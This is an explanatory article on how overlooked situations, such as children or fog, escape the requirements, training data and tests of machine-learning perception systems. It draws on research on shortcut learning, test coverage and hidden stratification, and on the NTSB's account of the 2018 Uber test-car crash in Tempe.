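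In one reported case, a model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

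*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and writes y for the label:

- in training: spurious ⊥̸ y | core
- in use: spurious ⊥ y | core

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In the X-ray example, the core part is the appearance of the lungs and the spurious part is the metal token. In the training data, the token provides information about pneumonia beyond what the lungs show, but at a new hospital it provides none.

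Learning a shortcut is a different problem from underspecification, though the two can occur together. In underspecification, several rules fit the training data equally well, so training might happen to produce the right one. A shortcut relies on a cue that adds real information in the training data. A model that ignores the cue scores worse on held-out data, so choosing the model with the best score favours the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks reflected the doctors' judgement, but they would not yet exist when the model was supposed to help with the diagnosis.

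When a data requirement is missing, a model can learn a link from its training data that does not hold in use. For *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) worked with two Siemens engineers on a component that detects cooling faults in electric motors. A broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow that cools it. If every vibrating motor in the training data also has a cooling fault, vibration alone looks like sufficient evidence of one. The group drew a diagram of causes and effects and used it to derive a requirement that the training data include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault. Another requirement was to record cooling faults at different surrounding temperatures, because a sudden change in the weather or the room can also heat the motor's surface. The method depends on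 engineers knowing the causes and putting them in the diagram, and the researchers list as an unsolved question how to tell when a diagram contains enough.

The pedestrian detector could learn a similar shortcut. If nearly everyone in the training images is standing on a pavement or a marked crossing, the kerb and the stripes help predict a person. A child who runs into the road between two parked cars differs in height from the people in those images and also lacks the surroundings the detector relies on.

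### Why confidence can stay high

Many learned components report a confidence with each output, and it seems natural to expect a low value for an unfamiliar input. A common way to calculate it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is a score that the model computes from the features of the image, and p is its confidence that a person is present. A score of 0 gives 50 percent and a score of 5 gives 99.3 percent. Nothing in the formula measures how far the image is from the training data. If a child on a wide road produces a score of −5 because most of the image resembles an empty road, the model is 99.3 percent confident that nobody is there.

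The features a model learns can fail to capture what is new about an input. The National Academies explain that deep learning represents only those aspects of an image that the training task requires. If the model never needed height to tell people from lamp posts, its internal representation may contain little information about a child's height. This is one reason a runtime monitor can miss that the height is new.

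Testing confidence scores on familiar data does not solve this. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the cases scored at 80 percent turn out to be positive. D'Amour and colleagues compared the calibration of two of their retinal models, which differed only in the random seed. The models' calibration was nearly identical on each of the four camera types used in training, but clearly different on a fifth, unfamiliar type. Similar calibration on the familiar cameras therefore gave no assurance about the new one.

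An object detector may give no confidence score for an object it misses, because it assigns confidence only to the candidate boxes it proposes around possible objects. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) placed objects from ordinary photographs in front of other backgrounds and tested five detectors. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, depending on the detector. In the fifth of the images with the least likely pairings of object and background, the share of objects with at least one matching candidate box fell by 22.5 percent, while the average confidence of matching boxes fell by only 3.3 percent. A braking controller that slows the car when confidence is low would get no warning about an object that has no box.

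Pasting objects into new scenes can create artefacts, so Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on unaltered photographs. Detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least typical surroundings than in moderately typical ones. They also missed somewhat more in the most typical surroundings than in moderately typical ones, so performance does not improve steadily with familiarity. Adding about 11,000 altered images to one detector's training data, roughly 9 percent of the total, reduced the number of objects it missed in ordinary photographs by 9 to 21 percent. This is encouraging for unusual backgrounds, but someone first had to recognise that the background should be varied.

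### Do pretrained models fill the gaps?

Developers often start with a model that someone else has trained on a much broader dataset. A pedestrian detector built this way may have learned from many thousands of images of children before the team adds its own images of adults. The lack of a term for children in the team's loss would then matter much less.

The BiT results support part of this argument. BiT's accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for ResNet-50, though BiT was larger as well as pretrained. But its copies still differed far more on images with altered contrast than on ordinary ones. Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that networks relied less on texture if it had been a poor guide to the label early in training, but that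 later training on data in which texture was a good guide could quickly reverse this.

Large pretrained models can also carry shortcuts. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an evaluation of ten models for analysing tissue samples. For all but one, researchers could identify the medical centre a sample came from using the model's internal representation, with 93 to 99 percent accuracy. In a second evaluation of 20 models, those with more training data tended to be more robust to differences between centres, but none was fully robust. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) shows that this information can affect diagnoses. Performance fell for most combinations of model and method as the link between centre and label in the data grew stronger. However, two models trained on both images and text held up well on one breast cancer dataset.

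Language models allow a more direct test, because developers state requirements in a written prompt and can leave one out on purpose. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers checked how often the outputs met the stated and the unstated ones.

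In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time, a strict standard that a requirement met in nine outputs out of ten would not meet. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Models reached the 98 percent standard for 70.7 percent of unstated formatting requirements but only 22.9 percent of conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather, which apply only in certain circumstances. An overlooked usage situation is closest to a conditional requirement, so the 22.9 percent figure is more relevant here.

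Performance on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as performance on stated ones. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, most results stayed about the same or improved, but 5.9 percent of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20 percent, almost twice the share for stated requirements. For example, moving from the May to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made outputs 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who had never written that requirement down would probably have had no test for it.

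Putting every requirement in the prompt can also make a model less likely to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o did so only 85.0 percent of the time when the prompt contained 19 requirements.

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones met more unstated requirements, so current models probably do better than 41.1 percent. A language model had extracted or proposed the requirements, and at least one of three human annotators considered each one important. Yang and colleagues did not observe developers at work, so the study does not show how often real prompts omit something important.

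Models can write consistent programs from an incomplete description, so a developer can't rely on inconsistent results to reveal that something is missing. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this by removing information from programming tasks and having models write ten programs for each. The programs became less consistent on average, but for between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of the incomplete tasks in one collection, depending on the model, all ten behaved the same way.

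## Why tests of the component alone still pass

The component test comes first and runs the trained detector on held-out images. A good result is real evidence, because the detector cannot have memorised images it never trained on. But if the held-out images show no children, the result is the same whether the detector would find every child or miss them all.

### Dividing one collection

Developers usually create held-out image sets by splitting a single collection at random. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70 percent to training and 30 percent to validation. A random split makes the two parts alike, so if one in 50 pedestrians in the collection is a child, roughly one in 50 will be a child in each part. If the collection has no children,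 neither part can have any.

Developers want the training and test data to be alike, and some check that they are. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) treats a split as adequate if the two sets share almost no samples, have similar distributions and lie reasonably close together. The check flagged three of its 121 test samples as suspiciously close to the training data and eight as isolated. This can expose an unlucky split, but it misses any condition absent from both sets, because the condition's share is zero in each.

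Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), who work at the car-parts supplier DENSO, object to the whole procedure in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* because dividing one collection leaves the relation between test data and operational data unknown. They would have the developer and the customer agree on a specification of the test data, derived from the environment in which the system will operate, before anyone collects the images.

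Their example of such a specification assigns 40 percent of the test data to fine days, 30 percent to fine nights, 20 percent to rainy days and 10 percent to rainy nights. It also sets a required performance for each condition. On fine days, when there are many pedestrians, the model must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles. On rainy nights it must recognise 85 percent of each.

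With a specification like this, a contractor who records only during school hours no longer determines both the training data and the test data. A customer can also ask why the table has no row for children, but if nobody asks, images of adults alone will satisfy all four conditions. Kuwajima and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still need methods for defining when test data are complete, and they mention a catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision as one possible measure. They did not try their proposal on a project.

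### How little a rare failure adds

The total error on a test set is the sum, over its subgroups, of each subgroup's share times its error:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Here w₁ is the first subgroup's share of the images, and e₁ is the fraction of that subgroup's images on which the detector fails. Every image must belong to exactly one subgroup.

In an invented example, the detector has an error rate of 1 percent on a test set of 100,000 images and always fails when a child crosses in fog. The table shows how the total error rate depends on the share of such scenes in the set.

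| Share of children in fog | Errors per 100,000 images | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the test set omits them | 1,000 | 1.00% |
| 0.05% of the test set (50 images) | about 1,050 | 1.05% |
| 1% of live use | 1,990 | 1.99% |

Fifty images on which the detector always fails add only about 0.05 percentage points to the measured error. A team could easily take that for chance, since random variation between test sets of this size can move a 1 percent error by about 0.06 points in either direction. If the test set contains no such images, the measured error does not change at all. If they make up 1 percent of live use, the total error roughly doubles, although the detector has not changed. The additional errors are all missed children, so even the doubled rate understates the harm.

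Two testers can measure different accuracies for the same component if their test sets contain different mixes of inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting each animal's results by its share in Germany divided by its share in the test.

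That correction fails for a subgroup the test omits. The subgroup's share of the test is zero, so the correction would divide by zero, and there are no results to multiply.

Even when test data contains each group in the right proportion, the overall failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a requirement that a train's detector miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. In this example, the detector misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the detector appears to meet the requirement even though it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock concludes that the requirement must hold for each group separately. Testers can check this only after someone has listed skin colour as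 a property that matters.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose instead that the detector makes no mistakes at all in n independent tests. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use this calculation for side effects they have not observed. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact expression, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the approximation, known as the rule of three, for samples larger than 30. After 3,000 images without a mistake, the team can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

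But p is the probability of failure on an image drawn in the same way as the test images. If all 3,000 show adults, the bound applies only to adults. Suppose that 1 percent of the people the car meets in live use are children and that the detector misses every one of them. Its failure rate in live use is then at least 1 percent, ten times the bound, even though the team calculated the bound correctly. If the team had drawn the 3,000 images at random from live use, the chance of getting no children would have been 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, less than one in a trillion.

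Reliability engineers use the term *operational profile* for the probabilities of different inputs in real operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that statistical testing requires each test case to be as probable in the test as in operation. A team that has overlooked children cannot meet this condition, because its test gives them a probability of zero.

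The tests must also be independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assess a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. Their calculation treats each decision as an independent draw from one fixed slice of operation, such as dry daytime driving in a city within a narrow range of speeds. They concede that this is only approximately true, since successive decisions may be connected. Camera images have the same problem. If 3,000 images show 30 people crossing the road, 100 of each, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent.

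Testing rare subgroups takes far more data than teams usually have. A million recorded pedestrians might include 200 children in fog, as in the earlier example. Even if the detector found all 200 and the images were independent, the bound on its miss rate for children in fog would still be 1.5 percent. Showing that a train's detector misses at most one person in 100 million would take about 300 million independent tests without a failure.

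### Coverage of an incomplete list

Since a low average error can hide gaps, engineers also measure *coverage*, the share of listed conditions for which the test set contains examples. They often count combinations of conditions, such as rain at night. But a condition missing from the list cannot lower coverage.

For *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) trained a model to mark railway tracks in images and counted how many pairs of labels, such as a kind of weather and a type of object, appeared in the data. The data contained 712 of 714 possible pairs, or 99.7 percent. However, they had chosen the labels by hand, and the weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog, so the count could not show whether the data covered fog. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the score for overlap between the marked and real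 tracks fell from 57.68 to 43.87 percent.

Real fog might have lowered the score more or less than artificial fog did. But coverage was nearly perfect even though the list left out a common kind of weather. If Sahu and Carlan had included fog, its pairings with the other labels would have had no images, and coverage would have fallen before they tested anything.

A covered pair may also have been tested very little. Sahu and Carlan note that a single image is enough to count a combination as covered. By the exact formula above, one success in one test is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent.

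A more formal list of operating conditions can still be incomplete. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) turns the coverage objectives of the European Union's aviation safety agency into a procedure for simulated near-collisions between aircraft. Engineers check whether the dataset reflects the distribution of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), add data where it does not, and then check whether the combinations of conditions are complete. Both checks take the ODD as given, so they cannot reveal a condition missing from the ODD itself.

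Coverage can be more informative if engineers also compare their list of scenarios with recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) examines whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the ODD and of the driving data. For the driving data, it proposes metrics based on time and on the road users present, and it suggests using them to justify the claim that the set of scenario categories is complete. A recorded child who fits none of the listed scenarios could lower such a score, showing the team a gap in its list. But this requires that the cameras recorded the child and that the software or the annotators registered that someone was there.

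### Failures hidden in the average

A model can fail on a subgroup without anyone noticing, even when the test set contains many examples of that subgroup, if nobody has labelled them as belonging to it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied an existing chest X-ray model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung), among other conditions, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients.

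The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers labelled the drains in the test set and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

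Relying on the drain is another shortcut, and it did not show in the average because 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The model did better on patients whom doctors had already treated than on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening and who most need a diagnosis.

A second model, for hip fractures, had an almost perfect AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1 percent of all 643 fractures but only 90.0 percent of the 38 subtle ones.

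A radiologist had labelled the hip fracture subgroups in advance, which works only for subgroups that whoever draws up the labels knows are important. Looking through the mistakes, as with the drains, needs no such list, but the auditor has to recognise a pattern and may miss a rare one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried letting an algorithm group similar images. In the chest X-rays, it produced one group with many errors, in which 17 percent of cases had drains, and one with few errors, in which 84 percent had them. It found no meaningful division in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

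In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that groups images by their appearance and by the model's predictions. On chest X-rays, it repeatedly found groups for which the model's accuracy was below 60 percent, compared with about 90 percent for most groups. When they divided the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, they found no group with accuracy that low.

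On images of skin lesions, the algorithm found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that the model classified with only 5 percent accuracy. The model must have mistaken nearly all the benign ones for cancer. The algorithm takes the model's predictions into account, so it unsurprisingly groups false alarms together, but a team would still want to know about them. It can be harder to say what the members of a group have in common. The groups in the chest X-rays, for example, did not correspond well to any recorded attribute.

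Recorded attributes often fail to identify the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information most readily available to developers. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), some failures depend on properties of the image signal that nobody enters in clinical records. The same paper adds that grouping images by a model's internal features also has a weakness, because training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task.

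All these methods need examples of the failure in the test data. The radiologist could notice the missing drains among the mistakes because one pneumothorax case in five had none. If every case in the test set had had a drain, there would have been no such pattern. Likewise, if the pedestrian detector's test images contain no children, these methods can't show whether it fails to detect them.

### Leakage is a different fault

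Engineers already know that *data leakage* can make held-out scores misleading. Leakage is the accidental transfer of information between training and test data, for instance when nearly identical images end up in both. The random 70/30 split described to Babu and colleagues caused leakage because a camera on a moving car takes many similar images of the same scene.

Leakage makes the score too high even for the situations in the collection, because some test examples are the same as training examples or nearly so. If a situation was omitted, the score can still be accurate for the others, but it doesn't measure how the detector performs in the missing one. Separating the data by place and time, as several of the engineers recommended, can remove leakage but doesn't add the missing situation.

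The warning signs also differ. Some of the engineers become suspicious when a result looks too good, and one recalled unexpectedly high performance in scenarios for which the team had little data. Others compare images for similarity or check where the vehicles recorded them. An omission may not produce a suspicious score, and comparing the images in the two parts will not reveal what is missing from both.

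But leakage can make a gap harder to see. Suppose a collection contains only one child, who crosses the road for ten seconds while the camera saves ten images a second. A random split puts about 70 of these images in the training set and 30 in the test set. The detector may then find the child in all 30 test images, and the team's table shows 30 children and no misses. If the team had kept each recording together, all 100 images would have been in the same set, and the team would have been more likely to notice that it had only one child.

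The engineers understood leakage differently depending on their jobs. Those working on data and models described it as overlap between datasets, while those in system design and verification were more concerned with whether the data represent every scenario. A company needs to check both, and could easily believe it has dealt with "data leakage" after checking only for overlap. All six engineers who work on data and models had come across leakage, some only in academic or personal projects, but none of the four in design and verification had. Ten people at one company are too small a sample to show how common the problem is.

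One engineer recommended keeping a permanent test set collected at entirely different locations from those in the training data. This addresses leakage, but it may also expose an omission by luck, for example if one of the new locations has a school.

### Independent teams, subgroups and stress tests

A company could give the testing to a separate team, as the National Academies recommend, and have that team collect its own data, but both collections could still lack the same things. Teams that use the same ODD, industry checklist and recording contractor are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each team has a one in five chance of forgetting to include children. Both would forget them only one time in 25 if their mistakes were independent, but with so much in common, the true figure could be close to one in five.

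Wiesbrock's proposal gives the second team a more definite basis for its tests. Testers, working independently of the developers, describe the objects and properties in the ODD and estimate how often each occurs. They draw test cases with those probabilities and can also compare them with the training data to uncover hidden assumptions. If their description includes age and they look up population figures, they will quickly notice that a training set has no children. The method requires a complete description of the ODD, so if the testers also forget age, neither the test cases nor the comparison will reveal the gap.

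Subgroup analysis can find a failure that the average hides, but it requires subgroup labels. The four street datasets in *Bias Behind the Wheel* had no age labels, so the researchers added 20,115 by hand before they could compare the miss rates of children and adults. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Like the size filter described earlier, the height minimum excludes children at distances where it keeps adults, so even a test designed to include children can leave out those farther away.

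Software can do some of the labelling. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) automatically labelled pedestrians' leg and elbow positions, the direction they faced and which of their joints were hidden, and then compared miss rates for each. A team using this method could discover that its detector misses people in a certain posture more often. The team would still have to choose to examine posture and have images of people in that posture.

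Stress tests can go beyond the collection because engineers alter the images or create new ones. They can also reveal the effects of underspecification. Sahu and Carlan's artificial fog and snow were both stress tests. Adding the snow to images of traffic signs raised the share of missed stop signs from 3.33 to 32.6 percent. In both cases, they had first noticed that a kind of weather was missing. General disturbances such as random noise require less foresight, but they can't produce images of children from images of adults.

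Some stress tests also produce images that may never occur in reality. When Sahu and Carlan generated images to trigger combinations of internal activity that the original test set had not produced, the model missed 98.33 percent of the stop signs. They say engineers should check whether such failures can occur in the operational design domain (ODD) before acting on them.

A team can also simulate an omission by leaving a known situation out of the training data. For example, it might train without any wheelchair users and then test whether the novelty detector raises an alarm when one appears. The National Academies describe this kind of test and warn that its error estimate is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones. An alarm for a wheelchair user would be little evidence that the detector would also flag a child, who may resemble a distant adult in the detector's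 input.

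## What final system testing can and cannot expose

Before system testing, people choose every image the detector processes. For a system test, the team installs the detector in a car with cameras, a controller and brakes. When the team drives that car on a public road, it can't control which pedestrians the detector encounters. A test drive past a primary school as pupils arrive can expose the detector to children for the first time, even if the requirements, training images and component test all left them out.

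### What the assembled car adds

A road test also uses the car's own sensors. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, point out that sensors in operation may be misaligned or calibrated differently from those that recorded the training data. For example, a camera tilted slightly upwards could cut a small child close to the car out of the picture. Czarnecki and Salay consider extensive testing and data collection in the field necessary to discover "unknown unknowns", which are relevant situations that engineers cannot construct from what they already know.

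In a component test, a missed pedestrian adds one error to a score, and the next image is the same whatever the detector reported. In the car, the controller acts on the detector's output, and the car's movement affects what the camera records next. Suppose that, to avoid braking for false alarms, the controller brakes only after the detector reports a person in five consecutive images. If the detector finds a person in 90 percent of images and its errors are independent, it will find the same person in any given five consecutive images only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Each miss restarts the count while the car keeps moving. Testing the detector alone would show a 90 percent detection rate, and testing the controller alone would show that it follows its rule, so neither test would reveal the delay in braking.

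A system test can also check whether the car stopped before reaching the person, as required, whereas a component test compares the detector's output with an annotator's label. A car that drives on when a child is in its path fails the system test even if nobody had thought of children. Some component errors turn out to be harmless, for instance when the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist but the car stops anyway. Czarnecki and Salay give the example of road damage, where overlooking slight roughness makes the ride less comfortable but overlooking a large pothole is unsafe.

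### How small errors build up

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared component tests with system tests in a driving simulator. The researchers used three publicly available neural networks that steer a car from camera images, and 90 scenarios that varied the road, weather, traffic and other attributes. In the component test, a network passed a scenario if its average steering error was less than 2.5 degrees. In the system test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The researchers chose these limits to match because they calculated that an error of 2.5 degrees takes a car at 30 kilometres an hour about a metre off centre in 2.7 seconds.

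| Network | Passed both tests | Passed only the component test | Passed only the system test | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46 to 63 percent of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the component test and failed the system test. The two exceptions were narrow, and in both the road was too short for the car to drift past the limit.

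In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The component test could not show this because an error in one image had no effect on the next. When the network steered, each small error moved the car, and the errors accumulated.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which engineers could trust the component test and skip the simulation. They found none that made the two more than 71 percent likely to agree. The networks came from a public competition in 2016, so newer ones probably make smaller errors. The rate of disagreement also depends on the chosen limits.

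Researchers still find differences between tests on recorded drives and tests in which the system controls the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that a recorded drive contains only the positions an expert driver reached, while a system in control must handle the positions its own actions lead to. Recorded road users also typically do not react to the system's actions.

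*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from tests on recorded drives and tests in simulation. For seven driving systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one predicted the simulated driving score poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be perfect. The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. Newer tests on recorded drives check for collisions and progress instead. For eight systems, the combined score from these tests had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulated driving score, where 1 would be perfect.

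Better component tests can therefore predict much of what happens in the assembled system, although the evidence comes from a small sample of eight systems. The tests still misranked some systems. The one with the best safety scores on recorded drives ranked third overall on those drives but fifth in simulation, where it lost points for driving too slowly. A high correlation also gives no information about situations missing from both tests. Engineers can search simulated scenarios for failures, but they have to decide what the simulator can vary.

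### The chance of meeting a rare situation

On a real road, a team can meet a situation that nobody put into a simulator, but it may have to drive a long way first. Suppose the situation occurs on average λ times per mile, at a constant rate and independently from one mile to the next. If the team divides m miles into n short stretches, the chance of meeting the situation in any one stretch is about λm/n. The chance of meeting it in none of them is (1 − λm/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λm) as the stretches get shorter. So

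P(at least one encounter) = 1 − e^(−λm)

The exponent λm, the rate multiplied by the exposure, is the expected number of encounters. In an invented example, a child crosses the road in front of the car in fog once every 2 million miles.

| Stage | Miles driven | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 200,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| System testing | 1 million | 0.5 | 39% |
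| Use by a released fleet | 8 million | 4 | 98% |

If an overlooked situation arises on average once every 2 million miles, a team has a 61 percent chance of driving a million test miles without encountering it. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 8,000 miles a year will almost certainly encounter it within a year of release, when the remedy may be a recall. By the rule of three, the team would have to drive about 6 million miles for a 95 percent chance of encountering it before release. If there were 100 different overlooked situations, each equally rare, the team could expect to encounter about 39 of them in a million test miles, and the other 61 would remain undiscovered when the cars reached the public.

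An encounter exposes a gap only if something visibly goes wrong and someone investigates. The child may wait at the kerb, or the test supervisor may brake before the software has to. If only half of encounters lead to a visible failure, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in a million test miles falls from 39 to 22 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the team drives in the same mix of conditions as the public. Suppose 1 percent of public driving takes place in fog. Because this situation occurs only in fog, one encounter per 2 million miles overall means one per 20,000 foggy miles. If the team never drives in fog, it has no chance of encountering the situation, even after another 10 million miles in clear weather. Driving 60,000 miles in fog would give it a 95 percent chance, the same as driving 6 million miles in the public's mix of conditions.

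System testing also misses situations that occur only in places where the team does not drive. A team that tests only in a business district will not see what happens outside a village school, however much it drives. As with data collection, comparing the driving log with the operational design domain (ODD) can reveal missing places and weather, but only if the ODD mentions them.

### The test crash in Tempe

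On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

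The car was on an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Uber tested at night but not in heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and lit by street lights that evening, so the crash happened in conditions the tests were meant to include.

To predict where an object would go, the software first classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then combined the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) with a goal that depended on the class. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as standing still. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and began again.

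Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
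| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
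| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history. From 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, it predicted either that she was standing still or that she was travelling along the next lane, so it did not expect her to be in front of the car.

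Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because a false alarm could otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during that second.

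After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds remained, which was too little time to stop within those limits. Deceleration could increase at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 metres per second squared. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

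### The classifier and the rules around it

The software made mistakes in two separate steps, classifying an object and predicting its path, and the investigators' documents do not always distinguish the two. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes both the wrong classifications and the wrong path to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

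The classifier was probably a learned component, since the NTSB says that developing automated driving relies on machine learning. It never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The investigation does not establish whether the training data lacked people pushing bicycles across dark roads, so the crash does not prove that the data omitted them.

The rules about goals and tracking history were design decisions. The software did not assign a goal, such as crossing the street, to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a path across the middle of a block from the person's observed speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The missing goal became dangerous in combination with an unstable classification and a rule that erased the tracking history whenever the classification changed.

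A rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would not have been enough to save Herzberg, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Keeping her tracking history might have saved her, since her earlier positions showed her moving across the road. After the crash, Uber made both changes, removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which classified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, early enough to prevent the crash. Uber ran this simulation itself. The software also included other changes, so the result does not show which changes made the difference.

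A component test could easily have missed the problem. An annotator might have accepted "bicycle" as the label for a woman pushing a bicycle, or the team might have counted that label as a minor confusion between two kinds of road user. A score based on separate images also does not measure how often the label changes over time. In this car, each change erased information that another component needed.

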